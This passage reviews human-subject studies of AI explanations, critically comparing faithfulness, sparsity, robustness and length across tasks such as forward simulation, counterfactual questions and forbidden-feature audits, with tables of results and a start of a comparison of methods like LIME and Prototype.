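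In forward simulation, the result depended on the proxy's budget. The first version of the paper, which covered only forward simulation and the forbidden-feature task, gives the proxy's accuracy on the two yes-or-no models:

| Model | Weights in the proxy's sum | Faithful | Sparse | Robust | Sparse and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-feature | All | 92% | 88% | 67% | 67% |
| One-feature | Two largest | 69% | 88% | 67% | 67% |
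| Ten-feature | All | 99% | 51% | 54% | 54% |
| Ten-feature | Two largest | 51% | 51% | 54% | 54% |

On the one-feature model, the faithful and sparse explanations are about equally good for a proxy that uses every weight, and the sparse one is clearly better for a proxy that uses only two. On the ten-feature model, only the faithful explanation helps, and only for the proxy that uses every weight. The proxy that uses two weights performs close to guessing with every explanation.

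In their summary of the simulation, Nofshin and colleagues favour faithful explanations for the forbidden-features task, robust ones for counterfactual simulation, and either faithful or sparse ones for forward simulation, depending on the budget. But for forbidden features and forward simulation, the best explanation depended much more on the model than on the task. On the ten-feature model, the faithful explanation was best for both tasks. On the one-feature model, the sparse explanation was at least as good as any other in forward simulation and also did well at forbidden features.

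### Why the sparse explanation beat the faithful one

Given how Nofshin and colleagues made the explanations, the sparse explanation's advantage on the one-feature model seems to support only a narrow conclusion, not the general one that people in a hurry should accept a less faithful explanation to get a shorter one.

One of the screens from their human study shows a case with four measurements. On a scale from 0 to 1, they are core temperature 0.9, glow 0.4, antenna length 0.2 and hearing 1. The explanation gives them weights of −0.13, −1, 0.6 and 0.5. A sum above zero means that the answer is "healthy":

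$$(-0.13 \times 0.9) + (-1 \times 0.4) + (0.6 \times 0.2) + (0.5 \times 1) \approx 0.10$$

The first and third products are −0.117 and 0.12, so they nearly cancel. They come from the weights that Nofshin and colleagues added to make the faithful explanation longer. The other two products determine the result. The weight on glow reflects the one feature that the model uses here, and the weight on hearing appears to act as a constant that sets the threshold at 0.5. A sparse explanation with only those two weights would give −0.4 + 0.5 = 0.10, the same result from two products instead of four.

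The limited proxy uses only the two largest weights, which here are −1 for glow and 0.6 for antenna length. These give a sum of −0.4 + 0.12 = −0.28, so a person who used the same two weights with zero as the cut-off would wrongly answer "sick". The added 0.6 has displaced the 0.5 that sets the threshold. The proxy learns its own cut-off from the training examples, so it can partly compensate, but it still uses the wrong sum. If the added weight had been 0.1 and its partner had shrunk to match, the two largest weights would have been −1 and 0.5, and the limited proxy would have got the same sum from both explanations.

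The comparison therefore shows that useless numbers harm a reader who stops early. It does not show that such a reader should give up accuracy for brevity, because on this model the sparse explanation loses no accuracy. Nofshin and colleagues found that it predicts the wrong output in 4 per cent of cases, compared with 7 per cent for the lengthened faithful explanation. The extra numbers in a long real explanation usually carry some information about the model. The ten-feature model imitates that situation better, and there the sparse explanation did not help a hurried proxy.

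### Diagnosing aliens

Ten of the 18 simulated studies produced clear differences between explanations. Nofshin and colleagues chose four of them to repeat with people:

| Task | Model | Explanation predicted to be best |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden features | Ten-feature | Faithful |
| Counterfactual simulation | Wave | Robust |
| Forward simulation, no time limit | One-feature | Faithful and sparse equally good |
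| Forward simulation, time pressure | One-feature | Sparse |

Each task has its own model, so the human study cannot separate the effect of the task from the effect of the model. If people do best with faithful explanations in the first row and robust ones in the second, the difference could come from the tasks (an audit and a what-if question) or from the models (one has ten weights and the other has a ripple). Testing forward simulation on the ten-feature model would have helped to separate these effects. The last two rows share a task and a model, so they allow a fair comparison of people with and without time pressure.

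The participants played medical staff treating aliens. In forward simulation, they judged whether an alien was healthy or sick. In counterfactual simulation, they saw that a measurement had changed since the alien's admission and judged whether its risk score had gone up or down. In the forbidden-feature task, they judged whether a doctor had used the alien's glow to make a diagnosis, which a new law prohibited.

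Nobody has prior knowledge of alien physiology, so participants had to rely on the explanation and the training. Nofshin and colleagues also presented the explanations as the opinion of an "alien researcher" and removed every mention of AI, in case people differed in how much they trusted it. These choices make the explanation's effect easier to see, but the alien setting also removes the knowledge of the field that a loan officer or a doctor would normally use to notice that an explanation makes no sense.

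Participants learned what the numbers meant (for instance, that a negative weight on a measurement meant that higher values were worse for the alien's health) but not how to use them. They studied ten training cases with the correct answers, wrote down a strategy, and then answered 30 test cases. Participants under time pressure also saw a countdown for the whole test and a suggested time for each alien, 13 seconds in one screenshot. The countdown ran only during the test, so they had as long as anyone else to work out a strategy.

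Nofshin and colleagues recruited 287 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and kept the 156 who passed the comprehension checks. Each person saw one kind of explanation in one of the four studies, so each group had 7 to 13 people, with a median of 10. Answers to a questionnaire at the end suggested that people noticed the intended differences between explanations. For example, those who received faithful explanations gave the highest ratings for accuracy.

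The loss of 131 people, nearly half, limits the results to people who can read a list of attributions and might also have biased the comparison. One check asked which measurement would most affect the alien's health. That question is probably easier to answer from two non-zero weights than from four. If more people passed with some explanations than with others, the groups that remained would differ in ability as well as in the explanation they saw.

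### How many predictions held

The simulation predicted 17 cases in which people would do better with one explanation than with another. Of these differences, 7 were statistically significant among all participants and 13 among the better-performing half.

Nofshin and colleagues used the Brunner-Munzel test, which is based on how likely a randomly chosen person from one group is to outscore a randomly chosen person from the other, and corrected for multiple comparisons. If the explanations made no difference, 17 tests at the usual 5 per cent level would produce about one false positive on average, even without the correction. The seven significant results are well above that, so the kind of explanation very probably mattered to people in at least some of these studies.

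The ten predictions that failed in the full sample are harder to interpret, because the study may have been too small to detect some real differences. If one explanation raised scores by a full standard deviation, which is a large effect, a one-sided test with ten people in each group would detect it roughly 70 per cent of the time, and only about half the time if the correction covered three comparisons. Because the tests were one-sided, they could also detect differences only in the predicted direction. If people had done better with the explanation that the simulation ranked lower, the result would have counted only as a failure to confirm the prediction.

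The count of 13 is weaker evidence, despite looking more impressive, because it comes from people selected for their scores on the same test. Suppose that two explanations are equally good, ten people use each, and no two people tie. The best five in the first group will all outscore the best five in the second in 1.6 per cent of experiments. If five people were instead chosen at random from each group, the figure would be 0.4 per cent. A statistical test that treats the best five as a random sample therefore underestimates the chance of a perfect separation by a factor of about four.

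Nofshin and colleagues had a sensible reason to look at the better half of participants. They noticed that people tended either to work out how to use the explanation or never to do so, and an explanation can't help someone who isn't using it. But they could have avoided the bias, for example by using participants' answers to 15 of the test cases to choose the better half, then comparing explanations on the other 15.

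The choice of test cases also affects the size of the differences. Of the 30 cases in each study, 10 were ones where the proxy had performed the same whichever explanation it saw. Another 10 were cases the proxy got right with the explanation predicted to be best, and Nofshin and colleagues looked for ones it got wrong with the others. The last 10 were cases it got wrong even with that explanation, which gave people a chance to contradict the prediction. This selection is a reasonable way to check whether people resemble the proxy, but it is a poor way to estimate how much an explanation would help on ordinary cases, because the mixture is artificial.

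In the discussion, Nofshin and colleagues write that they "easily observed" the simulation's notable differences in real users, especially among top performers. This somewhat overstates the results for the full sample, where fewer than half of the predicted differences were statistically significant.

### What people did with the explanations

Participants' written strategies show more about why an explanation helped or failed than the test results do. One researcher sorted these responses into reasonable uses of the explanation, misuses, strategies that ignored it, and no strategy. Participants formed reasonable strategies more often when their explanation had the property selected for the task in the simulation.

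Even so, reasonable strategies were uncommon. The table of strategies lists 36 instances among the 156 participants: 19 in forward simulation, 9 in the forbidden-feature task and 8 in counterfactual simulation. The low count is less discouraging than it looks, because only 5 of the 16 groups, roughly 50 people, had an explanation that the simulation predicted would be best or equal best.

#### Forbidden features

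The nine people with a reasonable strategy checked whether the weight on glow was zero. A faithful explanation consists of the model's own weights, so people need to do little more than this check. The answer is on the screen, and the task tests whether they notice it.

Sparse explanations misled people, as the argument about the compliance officer predicts. A participant who received them wanted to rely on the researcher but complained that "it seems to think Glow was 0 even in the non-compliant examples". The doctor had used glow, but the explanation showed it as zero because its weight was not among the top two. The participant could tell that something was wrong only because the training cases came with the correct answers, which an auditor in a bank would not have.

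Some people made mistakes that had nothing to do with the explanation's accuracy. Four compared the weight on glow with the other weights. One of them called a diagnosis non-compliant only if glow was among the three most influential measurements, which would let a doctor use glow as long as at least three other measurements mattered more. A bank could prevent that mistake by telling its auditors what counts as using a factor.

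It is also not entirely clear what counts as using a feature in the experiment. The written definition is the output standard from the three-feature loan model, under which removing glow has to change the diagnosis. But the training cases that Nofshin and colleagues describe teach the weight standard, under which any non-zero weight counts as use. The case for faithful explanations here is that they can show weights as small as 0.05. Weights that small seldom change a yes-or-no answer, so the case is strong only under the weight standard.

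#### Forward simulation

Fifteen people worked out the weighted sum for themselves and compared it with zero, although nobody had told them to.

Four others found a shortcut, which was to look for a measurement with a negative weight and call the alien sick if that measurement was above 50 out of 100. On the one-feature model, this works very well with a sparse explanation and requires no multiplication. In the case with glow at 40, glow would have the only negative weight, so the shortcut correctly gives "healthy". The lengthened faithful explanation adds a weight of −0.13 to core temperature, which is 90, and someone who applied the shortcut to that measurement would answer "sick". A short explanation can therefore save arithmetic and, by showing only one negative weight, reveal a rule that is harder to see in the longer list. This depends on the model having such a simple rule, which few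 real models have.

Four other people misunderstood the numbers and tried to match the measurements to the weights, as if the explanation described a healthy alien.

#### Time pressure

Nofshin and colleagues claim in their abstract that the effect of a limited cognitive budget was "confirmed with real users". In the discussion, they say more specifically that local faithfulness mattered for forward simulation without time pressure, and that sparsity mattered more under time pressure. They suggest this could explain why earlier experiments on explanation length seem to disagree.

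The 17 comparisons cannot establish the claim, because each compares two explanations within a single study, while the claim is about a change between two studies. To test it, one would take the sparse explanation's lead over the faithful one with the countdown, subtract its lead without the countdown, and check whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. Groups of about ten people are also too small to show that the two explanations were equally good without a time limit.

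Nofshin and colleagues also remark that time pressure affects real people more than the proxies. This is plausible because the limited proxy leaves products out of a sum but otherwise follows its strategy perfectly, whereas a hurried person may misread a number, forget the strategy or guess. If so, a proxy that only skips arithmetic poorly predicts how much an explanation helps people under time pressure, even if it ranks explanations correctly.

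The abstract's claim is therefore too strong. The simulation gives a clear reason why hurried readers might do better with a sparse explanation, and the reported human results fit it. But the longer explanation in that comparison contained numbers that only cancelled each other out, and no test compared the size of the sparse explanation's lead with the countdown to its size without it.

### What "robust" meant in counterfactual simulation

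The prediction that robust explanations would be best for counterfactual simulation is the most surprising of the four, because a robust explanation can be badly wrong about the case it explains. A short calculation shows why this prediction follows from the wave model.

Take the feature that adds $5\sin(20x) + 20x$ to the output. Its slope is

$$100\cos(20x) + 20$$

At *x* = 0.157, 20*x* is about 3.14, the cosine is about −1, and the slope is −80. The faithful explanation matches this slope and gives the feature a weight of −80, which suggests that raising *x* will sharply lower the output. If *x* rises by 0.314, however, 20*x* rises by 6.28, and the sine goes through one full cycle back to where it started. Only the straight line then changes the output, which rises by 20 × 0.314, or about 6.3. The robust explanation, which gives the feature its long-run weight of 20, predicts this rise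 correctly, while the faithful one predicts a fall of about 25.

If *x* goes up by only 0.01, the output falls by about 0.8, so the faithful explanation is right about the direction and the robust one is wrong. From this starting point, the output falls for any increase smaller than about 0.13 and rises for any larger one. The task, model and feature are the same in both cases, but the better explanation depends on how large a change people are asked about.

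The questions in the human study seem to have involved very large changes. In one screenshot, core temperature has a weight of 20 and drops by 15, so the straight line lowers the output by 300, while the ripple can change it by at most 10. Even for a feature with a long-run weight of 1, a change of 15 would outweigh the ripple. For changes of this size, the long-run weight always gives the right direction, but the slope at the starting point has the wrong sign about 44 per cent of the time for a feature with a long-run weight of 20, and nearly half the time for one with a weight of 1.

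In this study, "robust" meant faithful over a long distance. Nofshin and colleagues built the robust explanation from the wave model's true long-run weights, and they describe such explanations as more "globally" faithful. Their "faithful" explanation is faithful only very close to the case. For this model, they measured loss only at points within 0.05 of the case, where the faithful explanation's loss is about 3 and the robust one's is about 24. Over the distances that participants had to reason about, the robust explanation would have the lower loss.

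The result is therefore weak evidence that people answering what-if questions need stability for its own sake. A robust explanation with the wrong long-run weights would be just as stable but would lead people to wrong answers. This fits Bilodeau and colleagues' argument that answering a what-if question requires an explanation that is accurate over the range of the proposed change. A rejected applicant who could raise their income by 20 per cent needs to know what that rise would do, and a slope that holds only for the next few dollars may mislead them.

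Participants' strategies are another reason for doubt, because several people with robust explanations did well by ignoring them. They instead learned the pattern from the training cases, for instance that a rise in pulse rate lowers the risk score. When changes are as large as the one in the screenshot, the answer depends only on which measurement changed and in which direction, so a person can learn much of what they need from ten examples. People with faithful or sparse explanations saw equally informative examples but used this strategy less often. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that a robust explanation may be easier to ignore because it never changes, which leaves people free to focus on the measurements.

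If that is right, part of the robust explanation's advantage came from not distracting people, and showing no explanation might have worked almost as well. Every group in the study received an explanation, so we can't tell whether the robust explanations helped people or the others hindered them.

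## Experiments that change only faithfulness or only length

The alien experiment changed both the task and the model. Simpler experiments change one property of an explanation and keep the task and the model's outputs the same. If people's scores then differ by more than chance would produce, that property is the likely cause.

### Heatmaps that miss their target

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed only the faithfulness of explanations in a forward simulation task. Earlier experiments had mostly compared correct explanations with deliberately wrong ones, and Baer's team wanted to know what happens at levels of correctness in between.

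Baer and colleagues showed 200 people a series of curves and asked whether an AI would label each one A or B. Each curve had 200 points and wandered up and down at random, except for one added bump, 30 points wide, at a random place. An upward bump meant A and a downward bump meant B. The random part of the curve had bumps of about the same size, so the added one was hard to find by eye. A heatmap, which colours the parts of an input that influenced the output, showed people where to look. They still had to see whether the curve went up or down there, and to work out for themselves, from 20 practice curves with feedback, that this direction determined the label. They were then scored on another 20 curves without feedback.

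Baer and colleagues lowered faithfulness by sliding the coloured area sideways, so that it overlapped the added bump by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent. At 70 per cent, it covered 21 of the bump's 30 points and 9 irrelevant points beside them. Each person saw heatmaps with only one level of overlap. The coloured area kept the same size and appearance, so a less faithful heatmap was no longer or messier than a faithful one. No real AI was involved. The labels followed the rule, so Baer and colleagues knew exactly what a perfectly faithful explanation would show.

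| Overlap with the added bump | Mean accuracy (guessing gives 0.5) | Standard deviation | People who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.690 | 0.237 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 0.625 | 0.179 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 0.544 | 0.131 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 0.525 | 0.125 | 2 of 48 |

Faithfulness affected how well people predicted the labels. Those given explanations with 70 or 55 per cent overlap did significantly worse than those given explanations with 100 per cent. It is less clear whether reducing the overlap to 85 per cent did any harm.

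#### Why 85 against 100 per cent is inconclusive

When an ordinary significance test finds no difference, there may be none, or the study may have been too small to detect one. A non-inferiority test helps tell these cases apart. Researchers decide in advance how large a loss would matter, then test whether the data rule out a loss that large. Baer and colleagues set this loss at 0.10, or two extra mistakes in 20 curves.

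The 85 per cent group scored 0.066 lower than the 100 per cent group, with a 95 per cent interval running from a loss of 0.148 to a gain of 0.017. The difference narrowly missed significance in the ordinary test (*p* = 0.059), and the non-inferiority test could not rule out a loss of 0.10 (*p* = 0.206). So the study does not establish whether a small loss of faithfulness hurts people or is harmless.

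The main problem was that the scores varied widely. Baer and colleagues had planned for a standard deviation of 0.173, but in the 100 per cent group it was 0.237. If scores in both groups had varied only as much as planned, the same gap of 0.066 would have been significant.

Accuracy fell by only 0.019 between 70 and 55 per cent, and here the second test did rule out a loss of 0.10. Baer and colleagues suggest that there is a threshold somewhere between 100 and 70 per cent, below which further losses make little difference. But people at 70 per cent were already only 0.044 above guessing, so losing another 0.10 would have put them below chance. The two earlier drops, of 0.066 and 0.081, were about equal, so a steady decline that stops once people are guessing would fit the results as well as a threshold does.

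#### Two clusters of people

With a fully faithful heatmap, 23 of the 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 curves right, while many of the others scored close to chance. The average of 0.690 falls between the two groups, so it describes few people. At 70 and 55 per cent overlap, nobody got more than 15 right. Lower faithfulness therefore reduced the number of people who could predict the labels well, rather than making everyone slightly worse. Nofshin and colleagues had noticed a similar split among their participants.

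It is unclear why so many people failed with a perfect heatmap. Some seem to have misunderstood what it was for. When Baer and colleagues asked what pattern the AI used, 23 people across the four groups described the coloured areas but no feature of the curve underneath.

#### Predicting well and naming the wrong rule

Among the 23 people who predicted well with the fully faithful heatmap, 12 named the right rule, 9 named a wrong one and 2 named none. So someone could pass a forward simulation test and still be wrong about what the model relied on, which is what the compliance officer needs to know.

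The 100 per cent group predicted better than the 85 per cent group, but three more people in the 85 per cent group named the rule. That difference could easily be chance, so it is not evidence that the two measures rank the groups differently. Naming the rule is also a rough measure, since a person may recognise a shape without being able to describe it, and two researchers had to judge short written answers.

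People's sense of understanding did not reliably predict either ability. In the fully faithful group, 59 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 40 per cent in the 70 per cent group and 37 per cent in the 55 per cent group. Ratings correlated with accuracy only when the heatmap was fully faithful, and then only moderately. If a bank asked its staff whether an explanation was helpful, it would probably not learn from their answers that the explanation was unfaithful.

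The coloured area slid left or right at random, so people could not learn to correct for it. If it had always slid right, they might have learned to look further left, so an explanation with a consistent error could be less harmful than these results suggest. Because every group had a heatmap, we also can't tell from this study whether the 70 per cent heatmap was merely useless or drew people away from the right place.

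### When people can fill in the gaps

Baer and colleagues chose meaningless curves so that people would depend on the explanation. Words are different, because readers already know what they mean.

In *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, Nguyen (2018) asked online workers to predict the output of two text classifiers. One classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other classified messages by whether they came from a newsgroup about Christianity or atheism. Workers saw each text with highlights on the 10 or 20 words that one of several attribution methods ranked as most important.

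Nguyen first checked whether explanations with better faithfulness scores led to better predictions by workers. One score, closely related to comprehensiveness, was the average fall in the classifier's confidence as the top words were removed one by one. On film reviews, its correlation with the workers' accuracy was between 0.15 and 0.37, depending on whether the review was positive or negative and whether the classifier had got it right. On newsgroup messages, the correlation ranged from −0.16 to 0.34. So a higher score usually went with better predictions, but not strongly, and in one case with worse ones.

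A faithful explanation can fail to help people predict a model's output when the model's reasons make no sense to them. The classifier labeled one message from the atheism newsgroup as Christian because of words such as "thank", "mail" and "seminary". These words were more common in the Christian newsgroup, but few readers would guess that "mail" is a sign of Christianity. The workers saw that the text was about atheism and wrongly predicted that the classifier would label it as atheism.

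A correlation like this mixes the effect of faithfulness with differences between texts, since some are easier to judge than others. Nguyen's last experiment avoids the problem by replacing some of the ten highlighted words in film reviews with random ones. The classifier, the attribution method and the number of highlighted words stayed the same. Averaged over all types of review, the results were:

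| Genuine words among the ten highlighted | Workers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 86% |
| 8 | 80% |
| 6 | 76% |
| 4 | 74% |
| 2 | 65% |
| 0 (a separate test with random words) | 53% |

Accuracy fell at every step, with no sign of a threshold, but much more slowly than in Baer and colleagues' study. Workers shown only two genuine words still did much better than chance, while a heatmap that covered 70 per cent of the right place was nearly useless. The share of genuine words and the share of the right place covered are different measures, but it makes sense that errors would matter less with words. A reader who sees "terrific" highlighted can guess that the output is positive, even if the other nine words are noise, whereas someone looking at an unfamiliar curve must first learn the rule from the highlighted areas.

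Readers' knowledge can also mislead them. When the classifier wrongly called a positive review negative, workers shown ten random words correctly predicted its output only 36 per cent of the time, because they tended to judge the review itself. Workers shown the ten words picked by the attribution method in the table were correct 73 per cent of the time. Faithful highlights therefore help most when the model is wrong, which is when a loan officer most needs to understand it.

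### Longer lists of rules

Nguyen's study also tested length by showing workers either 10 or 20 words. With three of the four attribution methods, showing 20 words lowered accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points on film reviews and raised it by 2 to 4 points on newsgroup messages. Nguyen suggests that a few words can be enough to tell whether a review is positive, while the evidence for a topic is spread over more of them. But the fourth method showed the opposite pattern, and nobody tested whether these small differences were more than chance.

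Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested explanation length in three tasks. People used lists of rules about what aliens should eat or which medicine to give them. For example, a grumpy alien on a rainy day might want dairy or vegetables. Each list contained every rule the supposed AI system used, so the long and short explanations were equally faithful.

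Every participant did all three tasks:

- In simulation, they chose a recommendation that followed from the rules.
- In verification, they checked whether a given recommendation followed from the rules.
- In counterfactual questions, they judged whether a change in one fact about the alien would change whether the recommendation suited it.

*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier study with the same three kinds of complexity, used only verification and called for tests of the other two tasks.

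Lage and colleagues varied the size of the explanation in one experiment, with 2, 5 or 10 rules and 2 or 5 terms in each rule's outcome. In a second experiment, they varied the number of new concepts, which are combinations of conditions that several rules share. They either named a concept and used that name later in the list of rules, or spelled out the conditions each time. In a third experiment, they varied how often the same condition appeared in the list. They ran each experiment once with meals and once with medicines.

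| Change to the explanation | Extra time, medicines | Extra time, meals |
|---|---|---|
| One more rule | 1.2 seconds | 1.0 seconds |
| One more term in each outcome | 2.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| One more new concept | 6.0 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| Naming the concepts instead of spelling them out | 13 seconds | 7.9 seconds |
| One more repetition of a condition | 1.9 seconds | 0.9 seconds |

Adding new concepts and naming them had statistically significant effects in both settings. The effects of size were significant in only one, and the effect of repetition was significant in neither. So the number of rules is a poor measure of how hard an explanation is to use. People took about 9 seconds longer with 10 rules than with 2, but about 24 seconds longer with five new concepts than with one. They were also slower when concepts were named, even though naming a concept shortens the rules that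 use it, perhaps because they had to look up the definition.

Satisfaction mostly followed response time, with people rating the slower explanations as harder to use. The changes to the explanations had little effect on accuracy, and none of the effects was significant. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told people to put accuracy first and speed second, so people took longer instead of making more mistakes. This would also help explain why a short explanation might matter more under a countdown, as Nofshin and colleagues claim, since people couldn't take extra time.

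The result applies only to people who could already use the rules. Of 900 recruits, 367 passed the practice questions and stayed in the analysis. Longer lists may well have caused more mistakes among the others.

Lage and colleagues report the same trends in all three tasks. People took longer and made more mistakes on counterfactual questions than on simulation, but more complex explanations took longer to use in every task. This is evidence against the effect of length reversing between tasks, but it does not show that length slows people equally in each. In their statistical model, average time could differ between tasks, but an extra rule added the same number of seconds to each. To check that assumption, they would have had to estimate the effect of length separately for each task.

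### Two weights or eight

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) compared forward simulation with a task closer to the loan officer's. Across four experiments, a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model.

The first experiment presented the model, a weighted sum, in four ways. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and people either saw the weights or did not. The two-feature model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The eight-feature model kept these two weights and added six more. Both models had almost the same accuracy and gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all the apartments in the test. The shorter explanation was therefore as faithful as the longer one, as in Lage and colleagues' study.

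For each apartment, people first guessed what the model would predict. They then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The guess measured forward simulation, and the estimate showed how closely they followed the model's advice.

People who saw two weights were the best at predicting the model. People who saw eight were the worst, even compared with those who saw no weights at all. The eight-weight explanation was completely faithful, so a faithful explanation can be worse than none if it gives people more numbers than they can use. (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance, but it came out the same way in their second experiment.)

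This advantage did not carry over to the price estimates. On ordinary apartments, people who saw two weights followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without its weights. The model was more accurate than the participants, so on average they would have done better by copying it.

The last two apartments tested whether people noticed the model's mistakes. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model did not account for this odd combination, so its estimate was far too high, with the bathrooms alone adding $1,050,000. People who saw the model's weights stayed closer to this estimate than people who did not, so showing the weights increased overreliance. The number of features did not seem to have a strong effect.

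The later experiments help to explain why:

- The second used lower prices, typical of the United States as a whole, and found the same results.
- In the third, people estimated every price before they saw the model. Showing the weights then no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes.
- The fourth used only the two-feature model and dropped the step in which people guessed its prediction. Seeing the weights again made people worse at correcting mistakes, but a message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms removed the difference.

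Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the weights probably distracted people from the apartment itself. The third and fourth experiments fit this explanation, because the harm disappeared when people looked at the apartment first or read a warning about it.

People predicted the two-feature model's output better when they saw its weights, but caught its mistakes better when they did not. This is one of the clearest reversals so far, because the model was the same in both tasks. However, the reversal is between showing the weights and hiding them. Two weights were much better than eight for predicting the model's output and about equally good for catching mistakes, so the shorter explanation's advantage shrank but did not reverse. The evidence on mistakes also comes from only a few unusual apartments, all of which the model overpriced.

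*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) found a similar result on a different task, in which people used explanations to pick the more accurate of two models. The number of features had no detectable effect (estimate 0.02, 95 per cent interval −0.03 to 0.06). Together, the two studies suggest that a short explanation helps people calculate the model's output but does little to help them judge whether the model is right.

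### Leaving things out and getting things wrong

Lage et al. and Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al. could shorten an explanation without losing anything because the shorter version described a simpler model. Shortening the explanation of a complicated model means leaving out details or replacing them with something simpler, and these are different faults. If the bank's model uses *a*, *b* and *c*, then "*a* and *b* matter most" is true but incomplete, while "the model uses only *a* and *b*" is false.

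Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, varied the soundness and completeness of explanations separately in a study of a music recommender. An explanation was sound if everything in it was true of the system, and complete if it covered the whole system. The recommender found listeners with similar taste to choose artists, then used 100 decision trees to choose songs. A highly sound explanation described the 100 trees, while the least sound one replaced them with a single test, such as whether the song was loud enough. A more complete explanation showed more of the similar listeners, as well as how certain the system was and an overview of how it worked.

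Seventeen people each received explanations with one of four combinations of soundness and completeness, listened to up to eight recommended songs and said why they thought the system had chosen each one. Kulesza and colleagues scored their understanding by subtracting the number of wrong statements from the number of right ones. Three of the four highest scores came from people with the most sound and most complete explanations. Most people with the medium version scored near the bottom, although the researchers had expected it to work best as a compromise between too much detail and too little.

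Kulesza and colleagues conclude that completeness matters more than soundness. Two comparisons support them, because each changes only one of the properties:

| Soundness | Completeness | Understanding | Other reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Three of the four best scores | Mostly high trust |
| Low | High | Second-best average | The three lowest trust ratings, but the best ratio of benefit to effort |
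| High | Low | Among the worst | More trust than with low soundness, but more effort for less benefit |

Making the explanation less sound lowered people's understanding somewhat, and making it less complete lowered it more. But each group had only four or five people, so one or two unusual participants could have produced the pattern.

Kulesza and colleagues have weaker evidence for their suggestion that the detailed sheets about the 100 trees took attention away from the overview. People with highly sound explanations looked at the overview 0.8 times on average, compared with 1.4 times for people with the least sound ones, but half of the people with highly sound explanations never received the overview. If the average counts them as zero, those who did receive it looked at it about 1.6 times, slightly more often than people with the least sound explanations.

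The study measured how well people understood the whole system, not how well they predicted one output or found one forbidden feature. Its results are still a reason for caution about sparse explanations, because people given a true but partial explanation did not treat it as partial. Whichever version they had, people rated their explanation about as complete as it was accurate. A compliance officer would make the same mistake by assuming that a feature left out of the explanation was not used.

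### Which length people prefer

Recent experiments on length have often measured what people like. In a user study from *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025), participants compared pairs of explanations of why a system had scheduled meetings at certain times, and the researchers counted how many favoured the shorter one. Length was the number of other people's preferences an explanation cited. On a scale from 0 to 1, the effect was 0.28 for lengths of two and three, and about 0.6 for two and four. One or two extra preferences add little text, so people seem to be sensitive to length even in short explanations.

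In *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2026) compared detailed and summary explanations of the data used to train an AI system. The detailed ones required more mental effort, but people preferred them and felt they understood the system better. Revealing the details step by step did not reduce the effort, although people felt they learned more.

People can feel that they understand more without doing better. A web page about the same study, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, adds that people who saw all the details at once did not consistently write better critiques than people who saw a summary. Baer and colleagues found a similar gap between ratings and performance. These preferences help predict whether people will bother to read an explanation, but they are weak evidence of which length helps them most with a task.

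### Causes within a task and changes between tasks

Baer et al. and Nguyen showed that lower faithfulness can make people less accurate, but they showed this only for forward simulation. An unfaithful explanation might harm a rejected applicant much less if it still pointed to one change that worked, or much more if it pointed to a change that didn't. We can't tell which from either study, however carefully it controlled faithfulness.

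Lage et al. and Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al. each used the same explanations in several tasks, which provides some evidence on whether the effect of length varies by task. Neither found a task in which people clearly did better with the longer explanation. The shorter one saved time or improved predictions in some tasks and made little difference in others.

However, their short explanations were as faithful as the longer ones, and Baer and colleagues' unfaithful heatmaps were no quicker to read than the faithful ones. A bank that shortens the explanation of a complicated model makes it both quicker to read and less faithful. We can't estimate the net effect by combining these studies, because nobody knows how many seconds of saved reading would offset a 15 per cent shift in a heatmap. Measuring the net effect would require an experiment that uses the same model in every task and in which the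 shorter explanation is less faithful.

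## Comparisons of explanation methods across tasks

A bank that needs explanations will probably pick an existing method instead of building explanations with chosen properties. Researchers compare such methods by giving people explanations from each one and comparing their scores on the same task. Some also calculate metrics for each method to check whether the metrics predict which method helps.

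These are the methods in the main comparisons:

| Method | How it explains an output |
|---|---|
| LIME | Fits a simple weighted sum to the model's behaviour near the case |
| SHAP | Divides the gap between this output and the average output among the features |
| GAM | Replaces the model with one that adds up a separate curve for each feature |
| Anchor | Finds a rule under which the model nearly always gives the same output |
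| Prototype | Uses a model that classifies by similarity to stored examples, and shows the closest one |
| Decision Boundary | Shows a series of small edits that flips the output |
| Saliency | Colours each pixel by how steeply the output changes with it |
| SmoothGrad | Averages those slopes over noisy copies of the image |
| Integrated Gradients | Adds up the slopes on the way from a baseline image to this one |
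| Gradient-Input | Multiplies each pixel's slope by its value |
| Guided Backpropagation | Traces only positive influences back through the network, which mostly highlights edges |
| Grad-CAM | Uses a late layer of the network to highlight broad regions |
| Occlusion | Covers parts of the image in turn and records how the output changes |

### LIME and Prototype in two prediction tasks

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, made the first kind of comparison with 32 undergraduates, who predicted the outputs of classifiers. Some classifiers labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and others used census records to predict whether a person earned over $50,000. Participants did both forward and counterfactual simulation, first without explanations and then with them. The classifier was wrong in half the cases, so participants could not reliably predict its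 output by judging the review themselves.

The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after people received explanations. The first two columns group the same answers differently from the last two. "Composite" combines the other four methods, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Method | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation | Text | Census records |
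|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +5.7 | +5.3 | +1.0 | +11.3* |
| Anchor | +0.9 | +5.7 | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| Prototype | −2.6 | +9.5* | +3.7 | +1.7 |
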